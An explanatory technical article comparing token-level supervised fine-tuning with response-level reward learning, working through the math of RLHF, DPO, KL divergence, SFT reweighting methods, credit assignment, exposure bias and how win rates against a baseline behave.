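# Response-level reward learning and token-level supervised fine-tuning: how they differ and how win rates compare them

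## The two ways of training a model and the measure used to compare them

Supervised fine-tuning and reward learning are the two main ways of training a language model after pretraining on large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers and raises the probability the model gives to each successive token, which is a word or part of a word. Reward learning scores each answer as a whole and adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. When the score comes from human comparisons of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of chat assistants generally use both, with SFT first, so the practical dispute is over what reward learning adds to a model that has already had SFT. The usual evidence is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's.

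### Tokens, responses and the policy

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, normally until it picks a special end marker. The user's text is the prompt, written x below. Everything the model generates in reply, from the first token to the end marker, is the response, written y.

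Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

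A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and fragments that resemble web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained further with both SFT and reward learning, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but the further training changed how the model responded.

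### The three-step recipe on one prompt

The standard recipe for that further training comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 and has three steps: SFT, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert illustrates human comparisons with a prompt that asks the model to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The prompt is short enough to follow through all three steps.

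**Step one: example answers.** A person writes a good answer, and the model trains to predict it. Say the answer is "Air scatters blue light most", that each word is one token, and that the end marker makes a sixth. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, added up over the response:

SFT loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

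This is the cross-entropy loss, the same one that pretraining uses. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Correct next token | Probability before training | Loss (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| scatters | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| blue | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| light | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| most | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| end marker | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to about 6.4, and the whole response has a probability of 0.0016. If training lifts "scatters" from 0.1 to 0.3, the total falls by about 1.1 and the response becomes three times as likely. Developers mask the prompt's tokens, which leaves them out of the sum, because they want the model to answer questions rather than predict what users will ask. The sum does include the end marker, which is how the model learns to stop.

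Step two collects comparisons to train a reward model. The model from step one generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. In the lecture's example, the annotator prefers Response A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and that "it's basically just physics".

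A second model learns to predict such choices. This reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It reads the prompt and the complete response and gives the pair a score, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about paired comparisons, turns two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers one response:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

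The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

reward-model loss = − log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives A an 82% chance of winning, and since A did win, the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, A's chance would be 18% and the loss would be 1.70. Adding ten points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss. The comparison data therefore determine the gap between two responses' scores, but not how good either response is. Lambert points out that the preferred response may well be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

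**Step three: reinforcement learning.** The policy generates its own responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is the average score minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E means the average over prompts and over responses that the policy generates. π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model from step one, and β is a number the developers choose. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It equals the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's responses. If the policy gives Response A four times the probability that the reference gives it, that response contributes log 4, or about 1.39, to the average. After the penalty, the score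 of 2.0 falls to 1.86 with β at 0.1 and to 0.61 with β at 1, so with the larger β there is much less to gain from moving the policy further.

Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without the penalty, training can lead the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people would not.

In step three, the learning algorithm treats the whole response as one action with one score, whereas SFT has a separate correct answer for every token. The model also trains on responses it has just produced itself, called on-policy data, rather than on somebody else's answers as in SFT. The algorithm learns from low-scoring responses too, by making them less likely, which plain SFT on good examples does not do.

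Two other methods recur in the experiments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference model. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and gives the user the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights.

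### What an annotator sees, and how a win rate comes out of it

The usual way to decide whether a newly trained model is better than the old one is much like step two. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses from different models and chooses between them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, a paper from September 2026, prints the instructions for one such test, which compared a baseline model, an SFT-only model and a model with SFT and DPO in pairs. Annotators worked through three spreadsheets of 150 comparisons each, and every row held a question and two responses labelled A and B. The researchers hid which model had written each response and shuffled the labels for every row so that annotators could not learn to favour "A". They also asked annotators to ignore raw formatting marks in the spreadsheet, such as asterisks for bold type.

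Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model built for business use, describes a commercial developer's procedure more fully. Cohere keeps a fixed set of about 800 prompts: 350 general ones, 150 that call for reasoning or mathematics, and 300 about computer code. Its annotators wrote most of them from scratch, which lowers the risk that a competitor's model was trained on them. The company then used one of its earlier models to filter the set for prompts with several requirements, such as a request for a summary and a limit on its length.

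For each prompt, an annotator sees two responses in random order and first scores each separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). The annotator can then mark common kinds of failure. Last comes the preference itself, on a five-point scale: A much better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, B much better. On average 65 people contribute to one run of 800 comparisons, or about a dozen comparisons each. Cohere lumps strong and slight preferences together, having found that the finer scale did not change the ranking of models, though it did help annotators feel confident in their ratings. The result is a single number against a fixed competitor:

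win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A score of 50% means the two models are level. On the 350 general prompts, Command A scored 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, or about three more wins than losses. It scored 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same prompts.

Counting a tie as half a win is a convention that not all researchers follow. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), in which annotators judged which of two responses kept better to a stated set of values, excludes ties from the win rate and reports them separately. The same judgments can produce quite different win rates under the two methods. A model with 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses has a win rate of 60% if ties count as half a win and 75% if they are excluded.

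In real data the effect is usually smaller. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with plenty of data, but 21.1% where the two models were close. Ties are therefore most common where the verdict is easiest to change. Counting each tie as half a win shrank the margin at the tenth percentile from 0.133 to 0.105. Win rates from different papers may not be comparable unless the reader knows how each paper handled ties.

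Developers also use win rates to compare stages of training by running an earlier and a later version of a model against the same opponent. Cohere did this for the last stage of Command A's training, which it calls polishing. The model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 43.2% before polishing to 50.4% after it on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning, and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code.

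These gains are large by human judgment, but they do not isolate the effect of reward learning. Polishing began with SFT on the best of several sampled responses, then alternated between training on fixed preference data and reinforcement learning. The earlier version had also already been through reinforcement learning. A fair test needs two models that differ in reward learning and as little else as possible.

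### How the recipe has changed by 2026

Developers still use the three steps, but they now repeat them, reorder them and run them on far more data. Lambert estimates that the InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 example answers. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million, along with about a million preference pairs.

Few of those judgments come from people. In most of the popular datasets for DPO, a strong language model rated other models' responses, and those ratings determined which were preferred and which were rejected. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 skipped the rating step and took the preferred response in each pair from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their mix of human and AI preference data, and Lambert calls the exact balance in the latest models unknown.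 Cohere, which is more open than most about its reward model, trained it first on about 4 million samples that an ensemble of other reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 higher-quality samples with labels partly from human preferences and partly from models.

The other large change is the growth of verifiable rewards, which replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final figure from its response, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. Cohere sets the reward to the fraction of tests passed, or to −1 if the response contains no valid code. The reward still applies to the whole response, but it no longer depends on anyone's preferences. Because such a reward is harder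 to exploit than a learned one, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model.

Reinforcement learning has grown quickly. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularized it in early 2025, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, around 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By late 2026, Lambert was describing reinforcement learning as essential to building the strongest models.

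In one popular recipe, developers start with general SFT and then train several specialist versions of the model, each with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning in its own field. A single final model then learns from all the specialists at once, on responses it generates itself. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

A program can't check a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue the way it can check a sum. For prompts whose answers can't be checked this way, which include much of what people ask a chat assistant, developers still depend on someone's preference to train and grade the model. Lambert, who has built many such models, reports that reinforcement learning updates "generally help the model a lot", but concedes that the benefit is hard to quantify. The questions are whether scoring whole responses makes better models than SFT alone does,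 and whose judgment decides which models are better.

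## Theory: what each training objective rewards

Researchers often describe SFT as token-level training and reward learning as response-level training. The labels fit the way each signal arrives, but they make the objectives look further apart than they are. The SFT loss adds up minus the log probability of every token, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. The total is therefore minus the log probability of the whole response:

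− Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = − log π(y | x)

The six token losses for "Air scatters blue light most" added up to about 6.4, which is the negative natural log of 0.0016, the probability of the complete response. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) presents this identity before proposing to train text generators on scores for whole sequences. A model that gave every next token the right probability would also give every complete response the right probability.

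The methods differ more in who wrote the training text, whether training makes bad responses less likely, and how they divide credit for a response among its tokens.

### Whose text, and what kind of signal

Sorting the main methods by the author of the text and by the reach of the signal gives four combinations.

| | Someone else wrote the text | The model wrote the text during training |
|---|---|---|
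| A signal for each token | SFT | On-policy distillation |
| A signal for the whole response | DPO, in its usual form | RLHF |

In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes a response and a "teacher" model, usually a stronger one, computes its own next-token probabilities at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Developers use this method to combine specialist models. It trains the student on text the student wrote, as RLHF does, but with a signal for each token, as in SFT. RLHF differs from SFT in both respects, so a gain from RLHF over SFT could come from either one.

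DPO sits in the opposite corner, with one preference per pair of responses as its signal:

DPO loss = − log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and π₀ the reference model. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy triples the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with β at 0.1 falls to 0.61. The formula works even if the policy wrote neither response, though developers can also run DPO on fresh samples from the policy.

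The table doesn't show how each objective treats bad responses. SFT has only examples to imitate. Raising their probability lowers the probability of everything else, because probabilities must add up to 1, but SFT doesn't distinguish bad alternatives from good ones. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for a single position. The update raises the correct token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, in proportion to 1 − π, where π is that token's probability. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. Suppose the model gives "scatters" a probability of 0.1, and gives "disperses" and "absorbs" 0.3 each. One SFT step on "Air scatters blue light most" lowers the logits of "disperses" and "absorbs" equally, although only "absorbs" makes the sentence false. RLHF and DPO can lower the probability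 of the false version specifically, provided that someone has compared it with a better one.

SFT uses no negative examples, which helps keep training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as reward-weighted training in which every example has a reward of +1. This objective has an upper bound because no response can have a probability above 1. An objective that also lowers the probability of bad responses has no upper bound, because a log probability can fall indefinitely, and training on those responses can ruin the model. However, SFT keeps the policy close to the distribution of its training examples, which limits how far it can improve without new ones.

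SFT has another advantage on hard problems. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the reinforcement learning update for right-or-wrong tasks into a part that raises the probability of correct responses and a part that lowers the probability of wrong ones. The size of the first part depends on how often the model succeeds. If the model never succeeds, there is no correct response to reinforce. SFT in effect sets this success rate to 1, because the dataset always supplies a good answer, but it also drops the part that lowers the probability of wrong answers.

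### Forward and reverse KL

SFT and reward learning also differ in the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. For a target distribution q over responses, its two directions are:

forward KL: KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) × log [q(y) / π(y)]

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y) × log [π(y) / q(y)]

Forward KL weights each response by its share of the target. *TMPO* (2026) explains that it goes to infinity if the policy's probability for any response in the target goes to zero, so the policy has to cover all of them. Reverse KL weights each response by how often the policy gives it. A response that the policy never gives contributes zero, however common it is in the target, so the policy can concentrate on one part of the target. The standard names for these behaviours are mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely responses.

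SFT minimises forward KL, with the demonstrations as the target. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this for pretraining, which uses the same loss. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy loss minus the entropy of the target. Training cannot change that entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy loss also minimises forward KL.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, as Lambert derives. The objective was the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). A short proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the policy that maximises it:

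π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting π* back into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), so raising the objective is the same as lowering the reverse KL between the policy and π*. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that reverse KL is also the practical choice because it needs only samples from the policy, whereas forward KL needs samples from the target. Demonstrations supply those samples for SFT, but none are available when the target exists only as a formula.

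A small example shows what each objective does. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are both good, and C is false. Of the demonstrations, 45% give A, 35% give B and 20% give C. The average SFT loss is

− 0.45 log π(A) − 0.35 log π(B) − 0.20 log π(C)

The SFT loss reaches its minimum, about 1.05, when the policy gives each answer exactly as often as it appears in the demonstrations. A policy that gave the false answer, C, only 1% of the time and kept A and B in proportion would serve users better, but its loss would be 1.48. Because SFT treats every demonstration as correct, a model that minimizes this loss gives the false answer one time in five.

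The next example uses that model as the reference, with β at 0.5, a reward of 1 for A and B, and a reward of 0 for C. The factor for A and B is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39.

| Response | Reference (the SFT optimum) | Reward | Reference × exp(reward/0.5) | Optimum with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 45% | 1 | 3.33 | 54.4% |
| B (good) | 35% | 1 | 2.59 | 42.3% |
| C (false) | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 3.3% |

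C falls from 20% to 3.3% but not to zero, because the formula leaves some probability on every response that has some under the reference. The ratio of A to B stays at 9 to 7. Weakening the penalty reduces C's probability quickly, from 8.4% with β at 1 to about 0.001% with β at 0.1.

The improvement in this example comes from the reward, not the direction of the KL. A policy flexible enough to match π* exactly would reach the same percentages under forward KL. SFT would do even better if someone first deleted the C demonstrations, because it would then produce A 56% of the time and B 44% of the time. Reward learning and deleting demonstrations are both ways of using the knowledge that C is false, which someone must already have.

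The direction of the KL divergence matters when the policy cannot reach its target. Suppose a limited model can learn only an even policy, which gives each of the three responses a third of the time, or a narrow one, which gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Measured against the optimum in the table, forward KL is 0.29 for the even policy and 0.42 for the narrow one, so minimizing forward KL would lead to the even policy, which gives the false answer a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.53 for the even policy and 0.30 for the narrow one, so minimizing it would lead to the narrow policy, which is usually right but rarely gives B. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the same trade-off in reasoning models, where forward KL preserves variety but leaves some probability on poor answers, and proposes a family of measures between the two.

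The direction of the KL divergence also affects the path of training. According to a theorem in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), when a response's probability is far above its target, a step on reverse KL removes the excess more effectively than a step on forward KL. Response C starts this way, with a probability of 20% and a target of 3.3%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual contrast between mode covering and mode seeking is too simple for this setting. The reward, the reference model and β together define the target, and under common settings that target is itself concentrated. If the reference model produces two correct answers with equal rewards in a ratio of 99 to 1, π* keeps that ratio whatever the value of β. If answer A has a reward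 of 1 and answer B a reward of 0.9, π* multiplies the reference model's ratio of A to B by 2.7 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.01, it multiplies the ratio by 22,000, which practically eliminates B although its reward is almost as high.

Without a penalty, the average reward gives no reason to keep both A and B, since a policy that always gives A scores as well as any mixture of the two. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this collapse onto one answer as a flaw in using plain reward maximisation for language models. Losing variety may do no harm when a program needs one correct sum. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for training on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful.

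### Supervised fine-tuning rewritten as reinforcement learning

The basic method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, samples responses from the policy and moves the weights to make each one more likely in proportion to its reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in the weights that raises a quantity fastest:

∇ E[r] = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y)

SFT moves the weights along ∇ log π(y*), where y* is the demonstration. Multiplying and dividing by the policy's probability turns this into an average over the policy's own responses:

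∇ log π(y*) = Σ π(y) × [1(y = y*) / π(y)] × ∇ log π(y)

The term 1(y = y*) equals 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, so every other response drops out of the sum. For the demonstration, the two factors of π cancel. The part in square brackets takes the place of the reward. SFT is therefore equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1/π for an exact match and zero for anything else, including a correct paraphrase. "Air scatters blue light most" had a probability of 0.0016, so its implied reward is 625. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the reward falls to 2.

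Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, regard the factor 1/π as a defect. It puts the largest rewards on the demonstrations that the model finds least likely, which in their view leads the model to memorise odd examples rather than learn from the typical ones. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the very probability that appears in the denominator:

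response-level DFT loss = − sg[π(y* | x)] × log π(y* | x)

The marker sg, for "stop gradient", tells the training program to treat the probability as a fixed weight. The implied reward becomes 1 for every demonstration, as in training with verifiable rewards. Probabilities of whole responses are too small to make stable weights, however, so the working version applies the idea to each token:

DFT loss = − Σₜ sg[π(yₜ)] × log π(yₜ)

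The change takes one line of code, and it beat ordinary SFT in Wu and colleagues' tests on mathematics.

The derivation is correct, but it is weaker evidence of a defect in SFT than it may appear. The reward of 625 belongs to a hypothetical procedure in which the model samples responses until it produces the demonstration, which takes about 625 tries on average. SFT instead reads the demonstration from a file and gives it a weight of 1. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *GFT* that the factor 1/π makes gradients explode, but the update to a token's logit is proportional to 1 − π, which cannot exceed 1. Wu and colleagues themselves call the reinforcement learning view a theoretical lens. SFT does correct unlikely tokens most strongly, and the dispute is over whether that is bad.

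Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, object that unlikely tokens are often the ones worth learning. A model that already finds a demonstration likely has little to gain from it. They ask which weighting does most good for a given amount of movement away from the starting model, and arrive at a weight that peaks for tokens of middling probability:

InfoSFT weight = π × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(π)), where logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]

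The constant 0.93 approximates a model's average confidence in the tokens of its own responses. Applied to the six tokens of the example, the three methods give these weights:

| Correct next token | Probability | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| scatters | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| blue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| light | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| most | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
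| end marker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |

Only the proportions within a column matter, because developers set the overall size of the updates separately. DFT gives "scatters", the word that provides the explanation, a fifth of the weight of "blue", and InfoSFT gives it more than a third. For a technical term with a probability of 0.001, InfoSFT's weight is more than nine times DFT's but still below 0.01, so neither method would teach the term quickly.

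DFT also reduces the variety of responses, as the A/B/C example shows if each response is a single token. Weighting each demonstration by the policy's current probability makes the average update equal to the gradient of 0.45 π(A) + 0.35 π(B) + 0.20 π(C), which is largest when the policy always gives A. DFT run to its optimum would therefore lose a good answer along with the false one, and if C had been the most common demonstration, only C would remain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising average reward produces such collapse by itself, and that dividing the reward by the response's probability prevents it, leaving a policy that gives each response in proportion to its reward. SFT covers its data because its update contains this division by probability, which Wu and colleagues remove.

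Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar diagnosis with a different argument. When the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, raising the SFT objective raises a lower bound on the average reward, and they prove that DFT's bound is tighter. But each DFT update makes likely demonstrations more likely, which raises their weight in the next update, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and the policy drifts. DFT on 10,000 training examples made a model less accurate at medical questions. Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

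Other successors to DFT use information that demonstrations lack. Gan and colleagues apply DFT's weight only to tokens below a threshold probability, and train on groups of eight responses per prompt: one demonstration, three responses from a larger model and four from the policy. They score each response relative to its group, so training can make a poor response less likely. Wen and colleagues have the model attempt each problem twice and multiply the SFT loss by the fraction of attempts that fail. This puts less weight on problems the model can already solve, whereas DFT puts less weight on tokens the model finds unlikely.

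Li and colleagues identify a limit shared by DFT and other methods that only reweight demonstrated tokens. The weights are never negative, so they can weaken the push towards a demonstrated token but cannot reverse it. If a demonstration contains a false statement, these methods can at most give its tokens zero weight. A token's low probability is also ambiguous, since the token may be new to the model or the demonstration may be wrong. Writing the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own choices does not make the training on-policy, because every choice still follows a prefix that the model did not write.

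### How one score reaches many tokens

Formally, a reward model's score is the reward for the end marker, and every earlier token gets a reward of zero. The training algorithm then has to divide credit for the score among the tokens.

The simplest method treats the whole response as one action. The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so multiplying its gradient by the score scales every token's contribution by the same amount. In the sky example, a low score for Response B pushes down the probability of the true statement that light interacts with the atmosphere as hard as that of the filler "and stuff". These errors tend to cancel over many samples, because "atmosphere" appears in both good and bad explanations, while "and stuff" appears mostly in bad ones. The method needs no additional model and gives the right update on average, but individual updates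 are noisy, so it needs many samples.

Subtracting a baseline score reduces the noise. If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, a baseline of 0.25 gives correct responses 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, without changing the average update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning models, estimates this baseline from several responses to the same prompt and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in a response still gets the same value.

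The KL penalty gives tokens different signals, because the log ratio between policy and reference is also a sum over tokens. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, write the credit for token t as the final score minus β times the sum of the log ratios from t to the end. In a six-token response with a score of 2 and β = 0.1, the policy might depart from the reference only at the third token, by a log ratio of 3. The first three tokens would then each get 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, and the last three would each get 2. This difference reflects only how far the policy departs from the reference, which may have little to do with the quality of the tokens.

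An algorithm can use value estimates to credit tokens for their effect on a response's quality. Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation as a series of decisions, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and each action adds one token. A second network can learn to predict the final score from any state. If it predicts 0.6 before "and stuff" and 0.3 after, the algorithm can attribute the drop to those words. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, relies on estimates of this kind. They reduce noise, but developers have to train another network, and its errors lead the algorithm to credit the wrong tokens.

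A developer can also build a reward model that scores smaller pieces. *TLCR* (2024) labels individual tokens by asking GPT-4 to improve a rejected response with as few changes as possible, using the preferred response for comparison. Tokens that GPT-4 deletes or replaces count as negative, and those it adds count as positive. A classifier learns to predict these labels, and its estimate D that a token is positive becomes a reward of 2D − 1, between −1 and 1. Every token gets a reward, but the judgments about individual tokens come from GPT-4, since the human annotator only chose between complete responses. Whether a word such as "not" is right may also depend entirely on what follows it.

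Qiu and colleagues score sentences instead, because they argue that a single token often has no clear meaning to judge. A sentence's reward is the change in the reward model's score from just before the sentence to just after it. In their example, the reward is 0.74 for "Hello!" and 1.16 for "How are you?" Adding these changes with equal weights would only give the complete response's score minus a constant, so the model learns unequal weights. On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two responses, this version beat a response-level model by 2.7% on average. The sentence scores are still learned from preferences between complete responses, so nobody has checked whether each sentence gets the right reward.

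DPO yields token rewards without any extra labels. The implied reward for each token is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained DPO model to its probability under the reference model, and these token rewards add up to the reward of the response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *AlignDistil* that RLHF with this reward is equivalent to on-policy distillation from a teacher that combines the logits of the two models. The same objective can therefore appear in either row of the table of methods, as a score for the response or as a target for every token. The quality of the rewards depends on the DPO model, and they are usually less accurate than those of a dedicated reward model.

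### Exposure bias

During SFT, the model predicts each token after the correct prefix from the training data, regardless of what it would have written itself. This standard practice is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

If a model has a 1% chance of straying from familiar text at each token, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tokens without straying. In the worst case it never recovers, and its total error grows with the square of the length. Training on the model's own text removes the mismatch between the text it learns from and the text it generates, which is one theoretical argument for RLHF. The same argument supports on-policy distillation, but not DPO on other models' responses.

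An early remedy was to feed the model some of its own predictions during training while keeping the original text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can train the model to repeat words. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. They instead trained on a score for the whole sequence, based on its overlap with a reference text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, so a policy that started at random would almost never find a good one. Their method, MIXER, therefore started from a model trained on the ordinary token loss and gradually used reinforcement learning for more of the training, much as developers now run SFT first.

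MIXER beat both ordinary training and the early remedy for exposure bias at summarization, translation and image captioning. But MIXER was also trained directly on the kind of overlap score used to evaluate it, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reducing exposure bias. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) traces current on-policy methods back to this work and to earlier research on imitation learning.

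Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters in large models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model inevitably starts to hallucinate once its own text leads it outside the training data. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a student model's accumulated error after correct prefixes with its error after prefixes it generated itself, on 1,000 examples longer than 100 tokens. The gap between the two widens with length. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a similar measure, subtracting the student's error on perfect prefixes from its error on its own prefixes.

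Such measures treat the teacher's predictions as correct even after a flawed prefix that the teacher would never have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) tested a student with 4 billion parameters against two much larger teachers. It found evidence of ordinary exposure bias, but also of a "reversed exposure bias" that affects teachers when they supervise the student's text. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the teacher. Reward models have a similar problem when a policy starts writing responses unlike those in their training data.

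There is also reason to think exposure bias is often small. A theorem in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) bounds it by the difference between the student's and teacher's predictions on the teacher's own text, plus a term that grows with the square of that difference. The bound holds only if the prefixes the student generates are also reasonably common in the teacher's text. That condition may hold for a short answer from a well-trained model but fail for a long chain of reasoning from a weak one.

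*S²LMR* (2026) is a system that searches long documents in several steps. Training it on its own noisy earlier steps did more harm than training it on correct ones. The two versions scored within 0.04 of each other at the length used in training, but the version trained on its own steps got worse faster as documents grew longer. The system selects passages and does not write prose, so the result is only limited direct evidence about chat models. It shows that the harm from bad training signals in self-generated text can outweigh the benefit of reducing exposure bias.

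## Theory: what a win rate against a baseline measures

The win rate in a test is an estimate of an average over all prompts and all the responses each model might give:

win rate = E[P(y beats y₀ | x)]

Here x is a random prompt, y is a response from the trained policy, and y₀ is a response from the baseline. The win rate to expect from a given improvement is not obvious.

### A large improvement with a small win rate

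In the A/B/C example, the SFT model gave one of the two good answers 80% of the time and the false answer C 20% of the time. Reward learning with β at 0.5 cut C to 3.3%. The SFT model now serves as the baseline. Good answers have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, so under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator prefers a good answer to C with probability σ(1), or 73.1%. When two answers are equally good or equally bad, the annotator prefers each with probability 50%.

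| Policy's answer | Baseline's answer | Share of comparisons | Chance that the policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 77.4% | 50% |
| Good | False | 19.3% | 73.1% |
| False | Good | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| False | False | 0.7% | 50% |

The weighted average is 53.9%. Reward learning removed five-sixths of the false answers, yet the win rate is less than four points above 50%. A perfect policy, which never gave C, would have a win rate of only 54.6%.

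The main reason is that the baseline gives a good answer in four comparisons out of five, so 78% of the comparisons are between answers of equal quality. Annotators' errors shrink the margin further. If annotators always preferred a good answer to a false one, the reward-trained policy would win 58.4% of comparisons and the perfect policy 60%, the highest win rate possible against a baseline that is right this often.

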